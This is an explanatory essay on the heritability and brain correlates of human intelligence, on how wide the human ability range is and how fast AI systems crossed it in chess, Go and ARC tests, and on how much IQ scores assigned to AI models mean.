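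Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* recounts that both sides claimed victory. Those who favour high heritability attribute the low estimate of 0.33 to the test, which takes two minutes and has a reliability of only 0.61. Random error adds non-genetic variance, so dividing the estimate by the reliability gives the heritability of whatever the test measures consistently, which is 0.33 / 0.61, or 0.54. The correction is legitimate, but random error cannot explain all of the shortfall. On average across all the traits, the estimates from relatives in this study were only about 60 per cent as high as those from twins, and they were also lower for traits such as white blood cell count.

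The other side thinks the twin estimates are too high. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* notes that three methods give an average heritability of about 30 per cent across many traits. Twin estimates would be too high if people treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect their scores. They would also be too high if genes act in combinations, because identical twins share every combination and doubling the difference between identical and fraternal twins exaggerates the effect. Astral Codex Ten adds assortative mating, the tendency to choose similar partners, as a possible cause. But in an ordinary twin study, assortative mating should lower the estimate, because it makes fraternal twins genetically more alike and so closer to identical twins.

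Geography can bias DNA-based estimates too. Wainschtein and colleagues found that their heritability estimates for intelligence and education were considerably too high until they adjusted for birthplace. For a reliable test in adults, a heritability of about 50 per cent fits the evidence better than 30 or 80 per cent, but no single study establishes that figure.

### What brain scans and neurons show

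People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests on average. In 2022 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 86 studies with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in IQ. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would have an expected IQ of 103.6, but people with brains of that size would still vary in IQ nearly as much as the general population.

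In 2019, Simon Cox and colleagues found a somewhat stronger correlation of 0.28 in the UK Biobank, using a general factor from four tests. Brain volume combined with other overall measures of grey and white matter explained 5 per cent of the variance in middle-aged people and 14 per cent in older ones. The higher figure for older people may reflect differences in how well their brains have aged. Volume alone can't determine intelligence, since men's brains are on average about a tenth larger than women's but the sexes differ little, if at all, in average general intelligence.

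The relationship between IQ and the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is less simple. In a study published in 2006, Philip Shaw and colleagues repeatedly scanned the brains of 307 children and adolescents. The most intelligent children started with a thinner cortex than the others, but it thickened for longer and then thinned quickly in adolescence. A study that scanned each child only once could therefore link high intelligence with either a thin or a thick cortex, depending on the children's ages.

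Patterns of brain activity predict intelligence better than brain size does. In 2018 Julien Dubois and colleagues analysed how activity in different brain regions rose and fell together in 884 young adults resting in a scanner. The patterns predicted about 20 per cent of the variance in general intelligence among people whose scores they had left out of the calculation. The prediction used connections across the whole brain, so it didn't point to a single centre of intelligence.

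The most detailed evidence comes from living neurons. Surgeons sometimes remove healthy brain tissue to reach a tumour or the source of epileptic seizures deeper in the brain. Natalia Goriounova and colleagues (2018) examined such tissue from the temporal lobes of 25 patients. Patients with higher IQs had neurons with longer and more branched dendrites, the fibres through which a neuron receives signals. In computer simulations, larger dendrites helped neurons follow rapidly changing input.

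| Measure | People | Correlation with intelligence | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | over 26,000 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Resting activity patterns | 884 | about 0.45 | 20% |
| Length of dendrites | 25 | about 0.5 | 25% |

Small samples give unstable figures, and journals publish the striking ones more readily, so the table is not good evidence that explanations improve as researchers look closer. With 25 patients, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.75, or 2 to 56 per cent of the variance. The figures are also all correlations, so a stimulating life could have changed the brain instead of the other way round.

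### Schooling, iodine and lead

People with more schooling have higher IQs, partly because able pupils stay at school longer. To isolate the effect of schooling, researchers study cases where a law or a birthday, rather than ability, determines how long someone attends. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, one district after another. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study that compared the later IQ scores of more than 100,000 young men from districts that had and hadn't yet made the change. Each extra year of schooling raised IQ by an average of 3.7 points.

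In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies like this one with others. Their meta-analysis covered over 600,000 people, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*, and the estimate depended on the design:

| Comparison | IQ points per year of schooling |
|---|---|
| Children just either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.23 |
| People before and after a change in compulsory schooling | 2.06 |
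| People with the same earlier test score but different amounts of education | 1.20 |

The last figure is the least certain. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* casts doubt on whether additional higher education raises intelligence at all. Earlier test scores contain error, so two people with the same score can differ in ability, and the more able one is more likely to go to university. Some of the apparent benefit of university is therefore a difference in ability that existed beforehand.

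A couple of points a year is a lot compared with most attempts to raise intelligence, including the working memory training described earlier. Researchers don't know whether the gains add up, so we can't assume that twelve years of school add 24 points or more. They also disagree about what improves. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that school could improve reasoning as well as knowledge, because pupils learn better strategies and exercise their working memory. But *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* compared possible explanations in people tested at 11 and again at about 70, and found that education seemed to have raised specific skills and not the general factor.

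*Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) compared schooling with genetic and family advantages in 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11. Two years of schooling raised test scores by more than the gap associated with either polygenic scores or family status. School did not narrow or widen either gap.

Physical surroundings can have effects as large as several years of school. The body needs iodine to make the thyroid hormones that guide the growth of a baby's brain. In a 2005 meta-analysis by Ming Qian and colleagues of about 12,000 Chinese children, those in severely iodine-deficient areas scored 12.5 points lower than those with enough iodine. Such areas are often poor in other ways, so iodine probably explains only part of the difference. A randomized trial of 310 moderately deficient schoolchildren in Albania gives firmer evidence of cause. Those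 who received iodine improved more than the others on several tests, including one of reasoning.

Lead is harmful even in small amounts. Bruce Lanphear and colleagues (2005) pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from infancy. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre went with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a further rise to 20 went with a loss of only 1.9 more. They adjusted for the mother's IQ, the home environment and other factors, but could not rule out every difference between the families. In an earlier trial with 780 children, a drug lowered their blood lead but did not improve their scores, perhaps because the damage was already permanent.

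### Harmful mutations and better minds

If genes explain perhaps half of the differences in adults, one might ask why evolution has not spread the best variants to everyone. One answer is mutation load, the accumulated burden of slightly harmful mutations. Every child is born with new mutations, and a random change to a working brain is more likely to harm it than to improve it. People with the most harmful versions leave fewer descendants, but selection removes mildly harmful ones slowly, and new ones keep appearing. In the standard approximation, the share of a gene's copies that are faulty settles at

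q ≈ μ / s

where μ is the rate at which new faults appear and s is the proportion by which each fault reduces a carrier's number of offspring. If one in 100,000 copies acquires a fault in each generation and the fault costs 1 per cent of offspring, q is 0.001. Someone with two copies each of 10,000 such genes would carry about 20 faults on average. By chance, some people would carry 15 and others 25.

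Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, uses this account to challenge the inference that, because human brains are so alike, a designer who could build a dull mind would need only small changes to build a brilliant one. Grace compares people to a yard of rocket cars, some of which are slow because their fuel tanks are broken. An afternoon's repair could make one of those cars fast, because nearly all the design work is already done, but it would not help an inventor whose first home-made car moves at walking pace. Similarly, the most intelligent people may have fewer faults in a design they share with everyone else.

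AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues more generally that new mutations and selection would produce differences among people whether the human brain was easy or almost impossible to improve, so the differences don't show which is true. Other causes would be more informative. For instance, if people became much more intelligent by using more energy for thinking, that would suggest that enlarging a mind improves it. The link between brain volume and IQ suggests something similar, but the effect is small.

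The genetic evidence supports only part of the mutation-load account. Malawsky and colleagues confirmed that children with more damaging rare variants had lower IQs, but they cite an estimate that rare variants in the protein-coding parts of genes explain just 1 per cent of the differences among adults. Rare variants elsewhere in the genome add more. Across the 34 traits that Wainschtein and colleagues studied, rare variants of all kinds accounted for about 22 per cent of the heritability they found in DNA. Education had the highest share, at 43 per cent. Common variants accounted for most of the heritability. Some of those may be harmful too, since a variant that does very little harm can become common, but others probably have benefits that offset their harm.

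This weakens Grace's conclusion less than it weakens the mutation-load account. Thousands of small adjustments to a working brain, harmful or not, reveal little about how to design one. But they suggest that the existing design could be improved somewhat, because nobody carries all the favourable variants.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, a British physicist and a founder of quantum computing, thinks it is largely a mistake to look for the causes of intelligence in the brain. He believes people are universal explainers, able to understand any explanation that any other being can. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked him how this fits with the differences in test scores.

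Deutsch divides the question into hardware and software. The brain is a general-purpose computer, and any such computer can run any program given enough time and memory. So hardware can limit people only through speed and memory, and technology can add to both. If someone lacked a part of the brain needed for mathematics, a device that sent the same signals could take its place. The other differences are in software, which includes what people know, how their culture has taught them to think and what interests them. He mentions a friend who says he would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he does not want it enough to do the work. When some of Deutsch's relatives were forced to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

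Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults in a literacy survey could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that a problem so common could not be a hardware defect. He said these people in effect live in a different culture and would have to learn much of the surrounding one to raise their IQ, which he describes as the ability to function in that intellectual culture.

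He has more difficulty explaining why separated twins have similar IQs. He suggested that adults might unknowingly respond to some trait that identical twins share, perhaps their appearance, and so treat both twins in ways that affect their IQ. Jencks's red-haired children show that this is possible. But different adoptive families would have to respond to the trait in the same way, and researchers have never found such a trait. Malawsky and colleagues found that genes active in the brain contribute disproportionately to the link between rare variants and IQ, which is hard to explain if the variants affect IQ through appearance.

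High heritability doesn't refute the rest of Deutsch's view, though. He accepts that software can be partly genetic, present at birth but open to change. If a small inborn interest leads a child to read more, as in Plomin and Deary's explanation of rising heritability, then much of the difference in scores comes through knowledge and interest. The schooling studies also support him, since teaching raises scores. But in the study by Judd and colleagues, the same schooling left the differences associated with genes and family status intact. Deutsch could answer that children can attend school without wanting to learn, but unless that desire is measured separately, his answer would fit almost any result.

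Disability is harder for Deutsch's view to explain, because the evidence shows no boundary between it and differences in hardware within the normal range. Deutsch concedes that brain damage can prevent people from doing what others do, but he treats it as a separate case at the bottom of the range. Children with developmental conditions often share damaging genetic variants with parents who seem unaffected, and adults with such variants score lower on average. Small amounts of lead also appear to lower children's scores by a few points without disabling them.

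Deutsch's defenders answer that such differences are still only in speed and memory. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* restates the claim that these are the only limits and that people can always add more speed and memory. This preserves universality only as a claim about what people could do with unlimited time and with additions to the brain that nobody can yet make. Someone who would need three centuries to understand quantum mechanics is as universal as a physicist in Deutsch's sense, but will not understand it in a lifetime. Existing aids such as paper don't remove the differences, because tests of how well people combine relations predict how well they reason even when all the information stays in view.

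## Whether the human range is narrow or wide

All human brains share one basic design, yet some people quickly solve problems that others would not solve in a lifetime. On a scale that also included mice, chimpanzees and machines, people might therefore cluster near one point or spread over much of the length. This matters for forecasts about AI because, if the human range is narrow, a machine could go from below the least able person to above the most able one in a very short time.

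### One brain design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, made the best-known case for a narrow range in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He argues that people's scale of intelligence runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they deal socially only with other people. He draws a longer scale, where a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end and the long stretch to the right is unmarked. He says a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart. He also argues that they have the same brain parts and differ at most by minor genetic "engine tweaks", while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from theirs.

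Yudkowsky sees much room above Einstein, and as evidence he notes that people, with trillions of synapses in their brains, need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky would reserve that end for things like planet-sized computers, though he admits his examples come from science fiction and arguing from fiction is a fallacy.

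Brundage (2015) notes in *Taking superintelligence seriously* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom writes that a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds". In his talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he compares Kanzi, an ape who learned 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. He argues that the differences between their brains must be fairly minor, because their last common ancestor lived only 250,000 generations ago and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve. Bostrom expects AI to need many years of hard work to match a mouse, many more to match a chimpanzee and more still to match the village idiot, but only moments after that to surpass Witten.

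The comparison with Kanzi weakens this argument as much as it supports it. If minor changes to a brain can make the difference between using 200 symbols and developing string theory, the even smaller differences between people might also have large effects, and similar brains would not mean similar abilities. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a related problem in his review of the book *Superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. He argued that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power.

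Grace, who compared people to rocket cars with and without broken fuel tanks, also makes a more extreme comparison, between living and dead people. Their brains can be closely alike, and machines passed the level of a dead person long ago, but that didn't mean they would soon pass the living. A reader objected that electrical activity matters most and a dead brain has none. Grace replied that unintelligent and intelligent brains must also differ in important ways that don't show in their structure.

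### Large gaps in results

AI Impacts distinguishes how much better one mind performs than another from how much harder it is to build. The similarity of human brains has some bearing on how hard minds are to build, but the group's own evidence is mostly about performance. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. Human bodies also have nearly the same design, but the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

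Such gaps don't directly measure differences in ability, because small advantages multiply. Someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each of six steps in a research project gets about 11 times as much done (1.5⁶). AI Impacts concedes that learning, non-cognitive skills or several unrelated abilities could explain part of the large gaps.

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist, found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw this evidence. On his blog Slate Star Codex, he suggests that humans may be to brainpower what whales are to size. Once evolution has produced a way to make an animal much larger, even the differences within one species become enormous. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that took five years to reach 20 and continued at the same pace would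 need another 45 years to reach 200, including more than 37 years between the village idiot and Einstein.

The numbers are invented, and Alexander's attempt to find real ones shows how hard that is. The encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what its body size would suggest, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times, against three times from chimpanzee to human), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 units against 2). Alexander also cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. The men's range of 450 is not far below the gap of 550 between the smallest of their brains and the top of the chimpanzee range. But brain volume accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variance in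 IQ, so it can't show how far apart people's minds are.

### Wechsler's ratios

In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), the American psychologist David Wechsler, who later developed the most widely used intelligence tests for adults, tried to measure the human range. He asked whether the seemingly enormous differences between people are "real or only apparent". According to a review by the British psychologist William Stephenson, Wechsler collected about ninety sets of measurements, some covering 200 people and others nearly 100,000. For each set, he divided the value for the second-highest person in every thousand by the value for the second-lowest.

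| Measurement | Higher value divided by lower |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning task | 3.81 |

Most of the ratios were small, though they were larger for more complex abilities. Wechsler concluded that people differ less than most of us believe. He thought a genius has only slightly more capacity than an able person, but that this slight difference leads to vast differences in output. That would reconcile Yudkowsky's view that human brains are similar with Shockley's finding that researchers differ greatly in output.

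However, a ratio is meaningful only if the measure has a true zero. Body temperatures of 36.0 and 37.4 °C give Wechsler's ratio of 1.04. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 96.8 and 99.3 °F, and the ratio is 1.03. On the kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the ratio is 1.005. IQ, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, has no true zero, so Wechsler's ratio of 2.30 for IQ is just as arbitrary as the ratios on those scales.

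Wechsler's ratio is sound for card sorting, because speed has a true zero, but almost anyone can sort cards. Stephenson replied with an intelligence test that University College London gave to about 400 applicants a year, in which the corresponding scores were 50 and 400. Slower candidates rarely finished a question within its time limit, so they gained almost nothing from each extra question, and a longer test would have widened the gap. He argued that one could raise the ratio into the hundreds by choosing the people and the test. Stephenson agreed with Wechsler that people underestimate what ordinary ability can achieve, but he didn't think the ratios proved it.

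### One gap, several sizes

Chess has a better unit than most mental tasks. The Elo system, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, ties differences in rating to results. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player's expected score in a game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

For a player rated 400 points above the opponent, the exponent is −1, and the expected score is 1 / 1.1, or 0.91. Over 100 games, that player should score about 91 points. A lead of 800 points gives an expected score of 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, wherever the two players are on the scale.

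The same gap can still look large or small, depending on the measure. Suppose two chess players, rated 1600 and 2000, solve puzzles that also have ratings, so that each attempt counts as a game against the puzzle. The rating formula then gives the share of puzzles each player would fail. To compare the players by thinking time, suppose also that doubling a player's time adds 100 points to their rating.

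| Measure | Player rated 1600 | Player rated 2000 | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1600 | 2000 | 400 points |
| Failures on easy puzzles (rated 1200) | 9.1% | 1.0% | About nine times as many |
| Failures on hard puzzles (rated 2400) | 99.0% | 90.9% | 1.09 times as many |
| Time for equally good moves | 16 minutes | 1 minute | 16 times as long |

The two players make almost the same number of mistakes on the hard puzzles, but the weaker player makes nine times as many on the easy ones. If we count successes instead, the gap is larger on the hard puzzles, where the stronger player solves about nine times as many, compared with only 1.09 times as many on the easy ones. The time ratio depends on how much extra thinking helps. If doubling the thinking time added only 50 points, the weaker player would need 256 times as long.

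This explains much of the disagreement. The Putnam problems are so hard that many good mathematics students score zero, which makes the best entrants look infinitely better. Wechsler's card sorting is so easy that everyone succeeds and only speed varies. Yudkowsky's chimpanzee resembles a beginner rated 800, who would lose about 99 games in 100 to a player rated 1600 and almost every game to the world champion. The beginner could hardly tell from these results which opponent was stronger, although the champion is further above the 1600 player than that player is above the beginner.

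### How long machines took

Measuring the human range by the time AI takes to cross it avoids the problem of units. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a program from 1957, apparently the first that could play a complete game. One source rates it at about 800, the level of a human beginner. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't prove a higher rating. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above both Kasparov's 2851 at the time and Magnus Carlsen's later 2882, the highest human rating on record. The crossing had taken about 49 years. The early ratings are unreliable, but even if they were off by a few hundred points, the crossing would still have taken decades.

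AI Impacts (2020) also gives times for Go, for the strategy video game StarCraft, and for ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects in photographs. Its figures for draughts (checkers) are rougher.

| Task | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Above the best human | About 49 years |
| Checkers | Good amateur | World class | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner | Above the best human | Over 30 years |
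| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The games are strong evidence against the prediction that machines will pass through the human range in moments. Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year on the way from beginner to champion, and they took half a century because the two are more than 2,000 points apart. But Bostrom was right that human ability was no barrier, since the programs didn't slow down when they reached the champion's level. The best program's rating rose by about 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020, when it reached 3558. Measured in rating points, the human range covers roughly three quarters of the distance from a beginner to the best program of 2020.

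Go can support either view, depending on the starting point. Programs took decades to cross the whole human range, but only months to go from the level of strong amateurs to that of a champion. Alexander recalls that in 1997 the best program beat an 11-year-old only because the child gave it a head start of 11 stones. Until September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

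The tasks in the table are also a biased sample, as some of Alexander's readers pointed out. People stage contests between humans and machines only when both have a chance, so they don't hold them for tasks like arithmetic. Machines also stay in the human range longest on tasks where that range is wide, so those tasks are more likely to attract attention at any given time. As a result, machines appear to cross the human range more slowly than they typically do.

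### Recent crossings

AI performance has changed much faster on two tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, an American non-profit. In one of them, ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The best AI score rose from about 3 per cent in May 2025 to 84.6 per cent in February 2026, passing the human average of 60 per cent.

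ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions and measures how efficiently the player learns them. People can solve all of them. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best AI score was 0.5 per cent at the launch in March, and it measured 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. All three scores come from the Standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way.

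These results fit the narrow-range view better than chess does, but they don't measure a machine's progress from the level of the least able person to that of the most able. An average of 60 per cent doesn't show how widely people's scores vary, and both starting scores were close to zero, probably below nearly everyone who took the tests seriously. The foundation also looks for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. Such tasks tend to show a narrow human range, just as competitive games tend to show a wide one, because a game can have champions only if some people play it better than others.

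The unit matters here too. On a different harness, which rival developers could not use, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same games. That is about the same as the score of a person who solves everything, but Astra needed on average 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than human players, making it about twice as efficient by that measure. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses is larger than the gain on the Standard harness from July to September, so a model's place relative to people can depend as much on the surrounding software as on the model.

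### Time is not distance

A short crossing may mean a short distance or a fast traveller. Bostrom's own formula, which Brundage quotes from *Superintelligence*, separates the two. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power, or effort, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement. If both stay constant during the crossing, then

crossing time = distance × recalcitrance / optimization power

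A range that takes 50 years to cross therefore takes five if developers put in ten times the effort. Crossing the human range in chess took about 65 times as long as the rise on ARC-AGI-2. The human range could be wider in chess, chess could be harder to improve at, or the AI developers of 2025 could have had 65 times the resources of the early chess programmers. The 2025 developers certainly had far more money and computing power, so the difference in time is only weak evidence that the human range is wider in chess.

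Chess programs improved slowly partly because of how they played. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility needs about 35 times the computing power to look one more move ahead, counting each player's moves separately. If computing power doubles every two years, a 35-fold increase takes about ten years. Real programs improved faster because they skipped most of the hopeless moves, but much of their progress still depended on better computers. AlphaGo learned which moves to ignore, and its sudden rise may owe more to that change of method than to small differences in skill among the best human players.

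Researchers can't simply correct for effort, because they don't know how much it matters. Brundage reports that Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between spending on a technology and its later rate of progress. But Live Science reports that Astra cost about 75 per cent more per task than its predecessor on general evaluations by the company Artificial Analysis. The company's analysts questioned whether Astra's gains came from better technology or from more expensive computation.

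For predicting when machines will overtake people, how long AI takes to cross the human range matters more than how wide that range is. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from the apparent level of a village idiot to that of an Einstein, but he added that it still took less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That is far longer than Bostrom's few moments and far shorter than the time machines took to cross the human range in chess.

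There may be no single crossing time. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage also cites, regards intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes many good components, so it can't be improved in just one place. Self-driving cars support this view. Alexander's impression in 2017 was that they had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers. They had faster reflexes than any person and never got lost, but they could fail when there was ice on the road or an animal ran in front of the car. A machine with such a mix of strengths and weaknesses can stay within the human range overall for years, even if it crosses the range for each skill quickly.

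## What an IQ score means when a machine earns it

Researchers need some way to compare a machine with people to say when it enters or leaves the human range, and an IQ test is the obvious candidate. Psychologists have refined such tests for a century, a norm sample shows how people do on the same questions, and most readers know roughly what scores of 100 and 130 mean. In people, even a short test predicts other results, such as school grades. Matrix puzzles, which test reasoning, are also attractive because they are supposed to be new to whoever takes them, whereas a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, may pass a law exam by reproducing text it was trained on.

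### Machines on the Mensa test

The best-known IQ scores for AI models come from TrackingAI, a website where Maxim Lott publishes their results on an online test from Mensa Norway. Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) describes the procedure. The test has 35 visual puzzles. Models that accept images get the original pictures, and text-only models get written descriptions. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI can repeat the question up to ten times and counts the latest answer.

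In 2024 OpenAI's o1 solved 25 of 35 IQ test puzzles, scoring higher than about nine in ten people, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. The puzzles are public, so they or their solutions could have been in the model's training data. Lott therefore made a second set of questions and kept it offline.

The highest public score in April 2026 was 145, shared by two models. On the unpublished test, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 136 in July 2026, as ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports. Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable was next with 130, and no earlier model had scored above 130. About 1 in 740 people would score 145 or more, and about 1 in 120 would score 136 or more.

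Small differences on these lists mean little, because a lead of four points can come down to one or two puzzles. Mensa Norway gives human takers scores from 85 to 145, so the two leaders had reached the top of the scale. With 25 right answers, o1 had an IQ of about 119. Reaching 145 takes at most ten more right answers, so each is worth at least two and a half points on average.

How TrackingAI presents the puzzles matters far more. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026) reproduces the April list, in which eight models appear twice.

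| Model | Worded puzzles | Pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 | +72 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 | +6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 | −9 |
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 | −12 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 106 | 94 | −12 |
| GPT 5.3 | 136 | 109 | −27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 | −31 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 | −48 |

GPT 5.4 Pro ties for first when the test uses pictures and comes last when it uses words. Across all eight models, the correlation between the two sets of scores is about zero. Without GPT 5.4 Pro, it rises to 0.73, still well below the 0.95 that two versions of a very good human test can reach. Seven models are too few for a firm figure, though.

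The 73 probably reflects a fault in the procedure rather than weak reasoning. The closely related GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 133 on the same descriptions. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) also lists a model, which it calls GPT 5.5 Pro, with 73 on the public test and 130 on the unpublished one. This may well be the same entry. A psychologist who got 73 and 145 from one person would discard at least one of the results. Smaller faults of the same kind are a harder problem, because they could affect other scores on the list without looking odd.

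Pictures may be becoming less of an obstacle. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) notes that the ten best entries in June 2025 were all text-only. By July 2026, the picture versions of GPT-5.6 did as well as the text versions on the unpublished test.

### A broader human test

Matrix-style puzzles cover only a small part of what psychologists test. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues gave 18 language models a self-scoring IQ test from 1996 with 14 verbal, numerical and visual sections. They turned down the randomness so that each model gave its most likely answer. The smallest models scored between 89 and 110, and the largest between 111 and 131.

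The top models scored about 125 on the text questions but only about 103 on the visual ones. No model correctly answered any of the questions that asked it to count shapes hidden in an overlapping figure, and none scored above 20 per cent on finding the missing number in a pattern. Many of these models are now old (one was GPT-4, from 2023), so the zeros are not good evidence about current systems.

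If a person scores 125 on one half of an IQ test, a psychologist can be fairly confident that they will count at least some of the shapes correctly, because of the positive manifold in people. That confidence would have been misplaced with the machine.

Scores in the study also depended on how a model was set up, so it is unclear what exactly took the test. Microsoft's Bing Chat had creative, precise and balanced modes, which ran on the same underlying model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored up to 132, and the balanced mode did worst. A small model improved on its second attempt when a larger model acted as its critic, but a large model did worse on its second attempt with a small critic. People's scores also vary with mood and effort, but a paragraph of added instructions can't change a person's working style.

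### Turning benchmarks into IQ points

AI IQ, a website by the entrepreneur Ryan Shea, assigns IQs without giving the models a human test. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) explains the method. Shea takes 12 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for AI systems, and sorts them into abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. A curve for each benchmark, which the site describes as hand-calibrated, converts the percentage of right answers into IQ points. Benchmarks that are easier, or whose answers are more likely to have leaked, have lower ceilings. The final score is a plain average:

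IQ = (abstract + mathematics + programming + academic) / 4

A model that scores 140, 138, 134 and 132 in the four areas would get an overall IQ of 136, about where GPT-5.5 stood when it led the chart in May 2026. A model needs results in at least two of the areas, and missing benchmarks lower its estimate. GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, scores about 75.

Users praised the site for making a confusing market readable, and it may well put most models in a sensible order. But the IQ scores depend on the curves Shea uses to decide how many points a result is worth. In a human test, the norm sample determines this. No norm sample has taken FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that is one of the 12 benchmarks, and testing one would not help much. Nearly everyone would score zero, whatever their IQ, because they have not studied the mathematics. *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human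 IQ scale* notes that the site calls IQ a metaphor.

Even with perfect curves, the average would not be a rank among people. Few people excel in four areas at once, so averages of four scores spread less widely than single scores do. If the four areas correlated at 0.5 among people, the averages would have a standard deviation of

15 × √((1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4) = 11.9

An average of 136 would then be three standard deviations above the mean. That corresponds to an IQ of about 145, which about 1 person in 800 reaches, rather than 1 in 120. Makers of human tests avoid this error by comparing the total score with the norm sample again. In this respect, AI IQ understates how unusual such a result would be in a person.

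Several models get similar scores from AI IQ and TrackingAI. Claude 4.6 Opus, for example, scores about 129 on AI IQ and 130 on TrackingAI's worded puzzles. This agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right, since whoever draws the curves can see which results would look plausible.

The benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI progress is outpacing the tests meant to measure it. In May one critic of AI IQ pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games on which models then scored close to zero. By November 2026 ARC Prize (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent on those games, 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 made up AI IQ's whole abstract dimension at its launch, and with scores this high they can no longer separate the best models.

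### Equal scores, unequal ability

A machine's 130 means the same as a person's only if the test works the same way for both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance: takers of equal ability get equal expected scores, whichever group they belong to. They usually start from a simple model:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The loading is how many points the score rises for each extra point of ability. The intercept is a fixed amount a taker gets regardless of ability, and the error is luck. Suppose we also measure ability in IQ points, and for people the intercept is 0 and the loading is 1. Someone with an ability of 115 then scores 115 on average.

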